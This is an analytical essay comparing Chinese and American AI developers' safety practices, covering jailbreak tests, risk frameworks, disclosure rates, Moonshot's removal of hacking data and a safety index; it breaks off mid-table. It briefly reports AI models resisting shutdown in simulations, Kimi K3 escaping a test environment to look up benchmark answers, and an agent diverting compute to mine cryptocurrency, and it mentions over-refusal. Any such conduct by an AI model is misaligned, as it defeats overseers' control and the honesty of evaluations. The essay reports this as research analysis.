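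On the service-based view, tests of bare weights measure a product that hardly anyone uses. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Someone in a mental health crisis won't set that up at home. They will open an app, which can have protections that a refusal trained into the weights can't provide. A monitor can interrupt a harmful answer, and the operator can notice a pattern over several weeks and suspend the account.

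Supporters can add that a model behind the frontier adds little new danger. The podcast's host recalls that Meta seemed to think this about its Llama models, because closed models with similar abilities had already been public for about a year and any disaster would probably have happened by then. Supporters also trust the Chinese state to withdraw a dangerous model, and the host thinks officials could plausibly find even an unregistered operator by its electricity use.

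People who focus on the worst case reply that a criminal group can rent the 18 chips. Hardware also gets cheaper while the weights stay in circulation, so many more people may be able to run a model in a few years that only a company can run today. A year without disaster from closed models is weak evidence of what will happen with open-weight models, because the closed models had filters and their operators could ban users.

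Their best argument is that no one can recall the weights once they are abroad. The podcast's host considers this a blind spot in Chinese thinking, because no other government has China's power to make a model disappear. An epidemic that began abroad could also reach China.

Which view is more useful depends on the harm. The service-based view works well for harms that grow with the number of users, but badly for those that a single user can cause. Suppose services receive 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests and block them all. This would prevent almost all the damage from fraud, but with a pathogen, the one remaining request could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

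Chinese scholars also make the worst-case argument, so this is not simply a dispute between two national cultures. AI Safety in China summarises an essay by Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, who warns that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training and that this makes bioterrorism easier.

A developer that sincerely held the service-based view would put its safety effort into its own service. Moonshot seems to have done so to some extent, since it ran a crude filter on Kimi K3. DeepSeek's record is worse by this standard, because FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro succeeded through DeepSeek's own API.

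### Chinese work on catastrophic risk

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have written a framework for managing risks from frontier models. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab applied it to 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers. The tests covered seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
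- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

The lab's seven-item list overlaps heavily with the EU's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the EU's list as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The lab's list does not include subversion or damage to the national image.

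For each danger, the lab considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it or what else might go wrong, and which abilities would make that possible. It then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release green models with ordinary monitoring, but yellow models need stronger protection and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or release.

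The lab found no model in the red zone and none past the yellow line for cyberattacks, but it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A Chinese developer that read the report in July 2025 could reasonably have worried little about hacking. It had much less reason to ignore biology, because China's leading public AI laboratory had just said that most current models might need stronger safeguards there. The cyber finding now looks outdated, because Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

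#### The 45-degree line

The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed in a 2024 speech that safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a developer should stay on or above a 45-degree line. According to Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's monitoring platform plots 47 models in this way. The closed models, mostly American, tend to lie on or above the line, and the open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, used a Chinese principle and reached much the same conclusion as CAISI.

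The line is less precise than it looks because capability and safety have no common unit, so a tester who stretched one scale could move every model to the other side. The principle is more useful for tracking whether a single developer's safety has kept up with its capability over time. It also allows developers of weak models to put off safety work until their models approach the frontier.

#### Xi Jinping's speech

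At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". He ended by urging governments to keep improving their measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

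Experts disagree about how significant the speech is. Arcesati doubts that it shows concern about misaligned AI as Western researchers understand it. Sheehan considers the closing language unusually strong, but points out that China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI dealt mainly with prohibited content. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and became more interested once the models caught up. If Lu is right, leaders showed less interest earlier more because they thought the risks were far off than because they had different values.

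Officials may also have diplomatic reasons for talking about catastrophe. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the association that represents China in meetings with foreign AI safety institutes. They thought that its experts were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed it mainly to gain a role in global discussions. Some of the association's members apply both ideas of harm, testing models for damage to China's image and for willingness to help make dangerous chemicals.

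#### CAICT's ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's November 2025 report ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and how mature the technology is. CAICT rated losing control of a very advanced AI as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

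CAICT therefore agrees with Western researchers that loss of control would be terrible but disagrees about how soon it could happen. New evidence should change such a ranking. In 2026, Concordia AI and Fangcun both found that DeepSeek models interfered with attempts to shut them down in simulated tasks. Those tests don't show that disaster is close, but a developer would now need a better reason than CAICT's forecast for ignoring shutdown resistance.

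### Where different values are an excuse

Different values explain political filtering well, although legal pressure explains it too. They may also explain why a Chinese developer does more to prevent discrimination or maintain social order than an American tester would notice. The view that developers are responsible for the safety of the service they run can partly excuse weak refusals in downloaded weights, provided the developer protects its own service.

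Writing exploits has legitimate uses, and American models also do it when run without their filters. Z.ai could therefore reasonably decide that GLM-5.2 should write them when nobody has mentioned a malicious purpose.

Chinese evaluators also count it as a failure when a model writes malware for an openly criminal purpose. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests under advanced attacks. CAICT warned that such models could make large-scale automated cyberattacks possible.

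Helping someone make a biological weapon is a harm under either view, because it would threaten both social stability and individual lives. Shanghai AI Lab tests for it. A developer can still dispute whether answering a particular question amounts to such help. CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's biology answers were correct, and Z.ai could argue that a biology student needs many of the same answers, so this result is only moderate evidence of carelessness.

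DeepSeek can less easily make that argument, because V4 Pro refused FAR.AI's direct requests for harmful help and helped with weapons of mass destruction only when testers attacked its safeguards. Unless V4 Pro picked up its refusals from its training text, DeepSeek had trained it to treat these requests as dangerous. The company and its American testers therefore seem to have agreed that the requests were harmful.

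## Examining what developers disclose, promise and do

Test scores are indirect evidence of a developer's habits. Money, the tester's choice of attack and the difficulty of safety training affect whether a jailbreak works. They have much less effect on whether a company publishes the tests it has run, keeps a promise it has signed or removes a dangerous ability from a model before release. Chinese law has left most of these decisions to the developer, so they reflect its safety culture more directly.

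Companies also take voluntary steps to please customers and investors or to head off new rules, so the cost of each step matters. If a step is cheap, a company can't blame a lack of money for skipping it, but may take it only for good publicity. Taking an expensive step is better evidence that the company cares about safety.

### How often developers publish safety results

Publishing a test result takes little effort once someone has run the test. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but only if they were for an identifiable model version. The table combines figures from China Economic Review with those from SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026),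 a Russian account of the study.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Safety result published, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a matched result nor a complete lack of disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |

When results came out late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Results published six weeks after the weights still help researchers, but they come too late for anyone who has already built a product on the model.

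The results published on time also covered little. According to SecurityLab, only four of the nine launch documents covered how safely the model behaved, and only three reported tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such capabilities.

#### What the 857 releases include

The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese developers look worse than they are, because it counts releases rather than major new models, and developers often release one model in several sizes and formats. If a company releases ten variants and publishes a safety report on the largest, it scores 10% on a strict count, even though it has tested the model that matters most. The count also goes back to 2021, when language models could do much less harm and few developers anywhere published safety tests.

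Even if only one release in ten was a major model, and all nine launch results belonged to that group, only about 10% of major models would have had a safety result at launch. Reasoning models are nearly all recent and include the developers' most capable systems, yet SecurityLab reports that 93% of them had no published result. Old and trivial releases therefore explain only a small part of the missing results.

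Neither account of the study separates start-ups from large groups. The nine companies released 857 models, an average of about 95 each. That is far more than one would expect from a start-up focused on a single flagship, so Alibaba and the other large groups probably supplied most of the total. The 3.6% figure may therefore reflect their practices more than those of DeepSeek or Moonshot. Separate rates would be useful because a lack of money is a weak excuse for non-disclosure at Alibaba or Tencent.

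#### The missing American comparison

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases. The same method would probably produce a low figure for American companies too, since they also release small variants and specialised models without safety reports. They have sometimes done the same with more important models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

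Still, the leading American developers probably disclose more, because OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish long safety reports with their flagship models. But we can't infer the size of the difference from the 3.6% figure. A fair comparison would check what each company had published by launch day for its flagship releases over the same period.

Disclosure in America is also becoming less voluntary. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. American companies' disclosures from before those deadlines are therefore better evidence of their culture than their current ones.

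#### Tests that nobody publishes

China Economic Review points out that Chinese companies may run many tests without publishing the results. They certainly run some, because the filing process requires it, though those mostly concern content security. CAICT, the state-affiliated think tank, also tests Chinese models for more dangerous behaviour, but it has anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

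Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, which would help CAICT and perhaps the companies' engineers. But customers can't tell which model failed, and a company whose model did badly faces little public pressure to fix it.

A developer that tests carefully might also publish nothing out of caution. A company that publishes a high jailbreak rate admits that its model can produce prohibited content, and a Chinese company may not want its regulator to see that. But this would not excuse withholding the results of biology or hacking tests from the people who download its weights.

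DeepSeek has disclosed some unflattering results in its own technical papers and through an assessment it commissioned from Concordia AI. It probably wouldn't have commissioned the assessment if it wanted to hide its weaknesses. But the assessment came out two months after SemiAnalysis stopped counting and about three months after the release of the V4 Pro version it covered. People were already using the model when DeepSeek learned of those weaknesses, or at least confirmed them publicly.

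### Promises in Seoul and at home

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them, though the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain at what level the company would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

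None of the three Chinese signatories had published such a framework when the Paris summit began. The French company Mistral also missed the deadline. But writing a framework takes only a few people and no chips. By July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which had made no such promise in Seoul, had published a framework that any Chinese developer could have adapted. That made it hard for Z.ai and MiniMax to claim that the work was too difficult.

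It is less clear how much safety the missing documents would have added. The Future of Life Institute complained that even the fuller American frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. Its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) also found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Breaking a promise to publish is therefore some evidence of how seriously a company takes its promises, but keeping it may not have made the company's models any safer.

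In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a broader set of domestic safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers, to be open about what their most advanced models could do, and to create teams or other structures responsible for safety. ChinAI describes the alliance as working with CAICT to bring companies into its evaluations.

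DeepSeek released the easily jailbroken R1 less than a month later, but the company had probably finished most of the work before signing, so the promise could not have changed the model much. V4 Pro is a better test because DeepSeek had well over a year to prepare. A company that was attacking its own models should have caught the public jailbreak that FAR.AI later used on V4 Pro.

Companies have done no better at keeping their commitment to openness, judging by SemiAnalysis's count. But the commitments had no public deadline and no penalty, and "openness" is vague enough that a company could claim to have complied by publishing a technical paper about its model's architecture. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a particular date is easier to check.

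DeepSeek did not sign when the alliance held another round in 2025. The company may no longer have wanted to make the promises, but it may also have thought its first signature was enough, or nobody may have given the matter much attention. DeepSeek rarely takes part in public events. Its failure to block a known jailbreak is much stronger evidence about its culture than the missing signature.

#### Whether standards are the state's job

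Chinese companies might reply that setting safety standards is the government's job. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave this view some support in 2025. They commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires, and thought that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting made these companies more accountable in some respects than Western ones. A company that follows such rules may see little point in writing a separate policy.

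*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark for AI models. The problems it is meant to address include data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A company that waits for the benchmark could therefore have official tests for those problems long before it has any for hacking or biology.

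This reply works best for companies that never promised to set limits themselves. Z.ai made that promise in front of foreign governments, and presumably thought then that it was compatible with its position in China. Deference to the government also can't explain why developers publish so few results. A developer could report that its model answered 12 out of 100 dangerous questions and still leave the government to decide whether 12 is too many.

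By October 2026 at least one Chinese company was willing to state a limit of its own.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of cyber capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skills.

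According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the later stages of training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The company then removed both. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though someone must have chosen to include the exercises, perhaps to help programmers secure their own code.

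Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its in-house test, the models had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
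| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and V4.1-Flash come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over K3, but the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. K3.1 Pro is therefore much better at writing exploits than K3, which had worried British and American evaluators three months earlier.

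Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If the attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, a model that solves 90.5% of tasks in three tries would solve about 54% in one, and a model that solves 81% in three would solve about 43% in one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough. They suggest that the removal would slow an attacker somewhat more than the published scores imply, but it would not stop one who can try again.

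#### What it cost

Because Moonshot removed the data, its released model lost to DeepSeek's rival open model on Moonshot's own test, which the unfiltered version would have won. The company also had to find the relevant material, remove it from two stages of training and produce a second version for comparison while it was short of computing power. It may lose some customers who wanted the model for legitimate security work.

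Removing the hacking data probably did little harm to Moonshot's main business. According to Constantin, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could advertise a model that was nearly as good as the best American ones at ordinary programming and safer than it might have been. The choice would have been harder if removing the data had also made the model a worse programmer.

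Unlike training a model to refuse, removing data can still prevent misuse after someone bypasses the model's refusals, because the model can't use a skill it never learned unless someone trains it back in. That made removal a sensible protection for a model whose refusals FAR.AI could still bypass almost every time. Publishing the results with and without the removal was also unusually candid, because it showed how little the removal had achieved.

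However, Moonshot's limit is relative to closed models. Maier reports that the company justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the hacking ability of open models can keep rising as long as closed models stay ahead. The rule also doesn't account for the safeguards operators can put around closed models. Moonshot replies that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. They probably do, but the people who maintain old code often adopt new tools more slowly than criminals do.

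#### The pressure on Moonshot

Moonshot removed the data after several months of public criticism and official attention.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work |
| August | Moonshot drew criticism after K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online |
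| September | Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong |
| Mid-October | China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware |
| 23 October | Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data |

Moonshot had been less cautious in July. Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that it published K3's weights within days of the British and American findings, which let people run the model without the filters on Moonshot's own service. That decision is easier to defend because the same evaluation found K3 well behind the best American models. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, those models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average and K3 completed 17, according to NIST. Releasing K3 was therefore consistent with the limit Moonshot announced in October. The company may have held that view all along, or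 it may have chosen a limit that its earlier conduct already satisfied.

Knowing when Moonshot decided to remove the data would help to settle this. The export proposal probably came too late to have prompted the work, but the British and American report came three months before, early enough for a company to change its training plans. If Moonshot's records showed that it had decided before 23 July, the removal would be strong evidence of concern inside the company, whereas if it decided in August, with a share sale approaching, protecting its reputation would be an equally good explanation.

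These motives can also work together. Outside criticism often strengthens the position of employees who were already worried, and a company without such employees might have responded to the same pressure with a press release. Moonshot's response took technical work and made the model worse at something, so it is better evidence of concern than a signature on a list of commitments. It would have been stronger evidence if Moonshot had acted before anyone complained.

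### Accounts from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a personal blog post that spread widely in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He says he keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

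Liu fears a society in which a few companies keep the most advanced AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak versions. He says he joined DeepSeek and stayed because it gives its models away. He especially distrusts Anthropic, and compares the idea of it controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

For someone who believes this, publishing weights is a way to prevent harm, and delaying a release or weakening an open model would help the companies he considers most dangerous. Liu's post therefore suggests a motive for open release that is neither commercial nor careless. It also shows how someone sincerely concerned about one danger can give little attention to another, since in the passages Zhang translates, Liu doesn't mention criminals using the same weights.

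His remarks about the race are more worrying. An employee who thinks that slowing down is pointless has little reason to ask for another month of testing. Researchers at American companies make the same argument about their own competitors, so this attitude is not unique to DeepSeek or China.

One kernel engineer can't speak for a whole company, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. He also cut one passage short because he feared censorship, so he may have left out other things. But the response to the post suggests that his views are fairly common. Zhang found overwhelmingly supportive comments on sites popular with Chinese technologists. Some commenters dismissed the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as alarmism, and Zhang thinks that Chinese researchers increasingly see the American AI community as motivated by hostility to China.

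This distrust could weaken safety even at a company whose staff care about it. If engineers in Hangzhou assume that an American report on their model is propaganda, they may not check whether the jailbreak it describes works. Criticism from Concordia AI or Fangcun would then be more likely to persuade them.

Foreign visitors have collected other accounts, but these may be less candid. In Shanghai, practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that export controls and trade blacklists were now their main grievance, and several suggested removing Chinese companies from the blacklists as a goodwill gesture. People who want something from Washington have reason to choose their words carefully when they talk to Americans about safety, and some might exaggerate their concern to seem responsible. Liu was writing in Chinese for Chinese readers, so he is less likely to have tailored his post in this way.

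### What would count as direct evidence

None of these accounts explains how a Chinese laboratory decides whether a model is ready. Interviews about particular launches could. An interviewer could ask the people who tested V4 Pro whether they knew about the public jailbreak, whom they told and what happened next. Asking a junior engineer and a manager separately would show whether they remember the same events. General questions about whether safety matters would be nearly useless, since almost everyone would say yes.

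An anonymous staff survey would cover more people. It could ask whether respondents had raised a safety concern in the past year, whether anyone had acted on it, and whether they thought raising it had harmed their careers. Researchers would have to ask staff at American laboratories the same questions, because a figure such as 40% would mean little without a comparison. They would also need to convince employees that neither their managers nor the authorities could identify them, which would be difficult anywhere and especially in China.

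The best evidence would be records of releases that a company delayed or cancelled because of a safety finding. A delay loses a company sales and prestige, and dated documents are harder to embellish than memories. The nearest public example from a Chinese developer is Z.ai's plan to spend about two weeks testing GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. But the length of the delay was known in advance, so it is unclear whether a bad result would have extended it. Z.ai could clarify this by publishing what its testers found, what the company changed as a result, and who had the authority to say that the model was not ready.

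## Comparing developers to test the rival explanations

Comparing developers can test whether Chinese law or a lack of money is the main reason for weak safeguards. If law were the main reason, companies under the same regulator should have similar safeguards. If it were a lack of money, a rich company's models should be hard to misuse wherever it operates. When companies share a possible cause, such as a legal system, but their results still differ, that cause can't explain the difference between them.

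Comparing Chinese developers with one another would not show whether Chinese rules had weakened all their safeguards by the same amount. Comparisons between countries might, but American and Chinese companies also differ in money, chips and customers. Both kinds of comparison are therefore necessary, though neither is a controlled experiment.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) helps with both. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's reviewers graded five American developers, three Chinese ones and France's Mistral. Their evidence included benchmark results for every company's models except Meta's. In the table, higher scores are safer in the first two results columns, and lower scores are safer in the last two.

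| Model | Developer | HarmBench, jailbreak resistance | AIR-Bench, refusals | Attacks on agents that worked | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.94 | 0.86 | 44.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0.91 | 0.77 | 90.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Alibaba | 0.99 | 0.86 | No result | 99.5% |
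| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 0.80 | 0.94 | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.78 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 0.47 | 0.40 | 90.9% | 100% |

The institute calls the virology column a refusal measure but includes it in an average where lower is better, so the figures must be the share of questions that the model did not refuse.

### Different results under one legal system

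GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the most closely matched pair. Their developers face the same Chinese rules and publish the models' weights, and CAISI ran both models on its own servers without filters. The models are about equally capable. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and V4 Pro 90% on graduate-level science questions, 75% and 74% on fixing real software problems, and 42% and 44% on rewriting programs in another language. Yet GLM-5.2 had stronger safeguards, so the law, hosting and capability cannot explain the difference.

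The remaining explanations are money, skill, ideas of harm and priorities. The comparison can't rule out money, because nobody outside the companies knows what either spent on safety. But money is not an obvious explanation, since Z.ai had little revenue in 2025 and DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing.

The institute's benchmarks show the same pattern. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, did better than V4 Pro on all four measures, though only barely on virology. Its lead on AIR-Bench may partly reflect excessive caution, since it scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness. Every other model in the table scored at least 0.75.

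On HarmBench, the three Chinese models range from 0.68 to 0.99, a spread about three times the gap between the American average (0.93) and the Chinese average (0.82). On AIR-Bench, the Chinese average is slightly higher, at 0.86 against 0.83. Chinese models might have an advantage there because the benchmark takes its risks from government rules and company policies, including Chinese ones, but they also match the American average, at 0.81, in the part that covers cybersecurity and operational misuse.

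Moonshot is harder to compare with the other developers because the institute did not grade it. Two Chinese tests give conflicting results on whether its Kimi K2.5 resists attacks better than DeepSeek-V3.2, and FAR.AI's strongest attacks succeed against newer models from both companies almost every time. A test that hard can hide real differences between developers, just as an easy one can. The evidence of better protection than DeepSeek's is therefore stronger for Z.ai than for Moonshot.

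### Anthropic and OpenAI against Meta and xAI

American developers share a legal system too, and the large ones all have money and access to advanced chips. If law, money and chips were the main causes of good safety practice, these companies should score similarly. But in the index, Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4, a difference roughly twice the average gap between American and Chinese companies.

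The low scores have different causes. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta had a reasonable policy for employees who report concerns, but it also enforced an agreement that bars a former director from criticising the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Someone who read only the policy would have misjudged how Meta treats dissent.

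xAI's conduct after a public failure is also informative. In early 2026, researchers found that Grok had created about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later it announced restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Neither Chinese law nor a shortage of chips can explain why xAI left that gap open.

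Chinese companies have sometimes reacted better. In 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone could open a DeepSeek database holding more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of being warned, but never replied to Wiz. Alibaba researchers disclosed in a paper that an agent they were training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and the institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly.

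A high score doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly warned that a user's conversations suggested an imminent risk of serious harm, and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. The case is unusually direct evidence about culture because it shows how a company responded to a warning from its staff. There are no comparable public accounts from DeepSeek or Z.ai, but similar incidents may have gone unreported. The institute's reviewers disagreed about how to treat such silence.

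#### Why Google's model answered the virology questions

The Chinese models answered nearly every virology question, but so did Google's Gemini. Another American model, xAI's Grok, refused more than half. Google can afford safeguards and doesn't have to complete a Chinese filing, so neither a lack of money nor Chinese law is necessary for a model to answer this freely.

Google may have thought the refusals unnecessary. It had assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro as below its safety framework's alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their own models needed stronger protection, and those models refused more questions.

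DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai may have reached the same conclusion as Google about their models, but the institute found no published details of any such assessment. Outsiders can criticise Google's reasoning because it was published, but they can't tell whether the Chinese developers made a judgement at all. Publishing their reasoning would have made it easier to distinguish neglect from disagreement, though it wouldn't in itself have made the models safer.

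### Mistral and the effect of open weights

Mistral publishes the weights of its best models, as DeepSeek and Z.ai do, but operates under European law. It came last in the index with 0.33, and its model did worst on HarmBench and AIR-Bench. Weak safeguards can therefore arise without Chinese regulation. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has often dismissed warnings about extreme AI risks as "distraction tactics", so his view of harm may explain part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because AIR-Bench covers many ordinary harms, such as fraud and privacy violations.

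Mistral's result also points to a difference between open-weight and closed models, which a comparison of two countries would miss. The three open-weight models in the table have the three lowest HarmBench scores and average 0.65, while the five closed models average 0.94. This gap is nearly three times the gap between countries, and Alibaba's closed model ties with OpenAI's for the highest score.

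Filters may explain part of the pattern, since the institute doesn't say which ones were active. Developers that release weights also have less reason to train refusals that users can remove. With eight models the pattern could be a coincidence, and it doesn't appear in AIR-Bench, where GLM-5.1 has the highest score. Still, some of the difference between an open Chinese model and a closed American one probably comes from the form of release.

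### How the index turns evidence into a score

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

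Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in each area was the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score was the average of its six area grades.

| Developer | Country | Overall score |
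|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59, so on these scores slightly less than half of the gap disappears. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast argued that most of it would. Excluding those two companies also favors China, since they are the two highest-scoring American companies and no Chinese ones are removed.

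#### How much of the variation lies between the countries

Dividing the total variation in scores into a part between countries and a part within them helps show how well a company's country predicts its score, which the gap between averages doesn't show. Mistral has to be left out because a country with only one company has no variation within it.

The average of the eight remaining scores is 1.39. Squaring each company's distance from that average and adding the results gives a total of 4.72. To find the part between countries, replace each company's score with its country's average and repeat the calculation:

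5 × (1.78 − 1.39)² + 3 × (0.74 − 1.39)² ≈ 2.04

Country accounts for about 43% of the variation in the scores (2.04 divided by 4.72, using unrounded averages). The other 57% comes from differences between companies in the same country. Differences among American companies make up 54% of the total variation, and differences among Chinese companies make up only 2%.

The Chinese companies look much more alike here than they do on HarmBench. They may have similar practices, but low scores also leave little room for differences to show. A company that publishes no safety framework scores close to zero on that measure, however carefully its engineers work.

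#### Why eight companies allow only a rough reading

Chance alone would produce some difference between the countries. If someone assigned the label "Chinese" to three of the eight companies at random, country would account for about 14% of the variation on average. Of the 56 ways to choose three companies from eight, three give an average as low as the real Chinese one. The country gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but eight companies are too few to establish it firmly. The institute also chose the companies mainly for the strength of their models, not at random.

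A single company can change the result a great deal. Without xAI, country would account for 74% of the variation instead of 43%, because the remaining American companies would look much more consistent, even though the Chinese ones had not changed.

The reviewers' judgements add further uncertainty, and readers can't see how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. As a rough check, the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), shows a broadly similar pattern seven months earlier. The gap between the countries was 0.83, or 0.41 without Anthropic and OpenAI, and 39% of the variation in scores was between countries.

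The order of the weaker companies changed. By the summer, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 to 0.47. Some of these changes may reflect the companies' conduct, but the panel also changed, and the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents. A difference of a few tenths between two companies, such as the one between DeepSeek and xAI, means very little.

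### What the index rewards

The index measures both what companies document and how their models behave. Averaging the letter grades for each area partly separates the two. These averages are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores, and an F can mean anything below 0.7.

| Area | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
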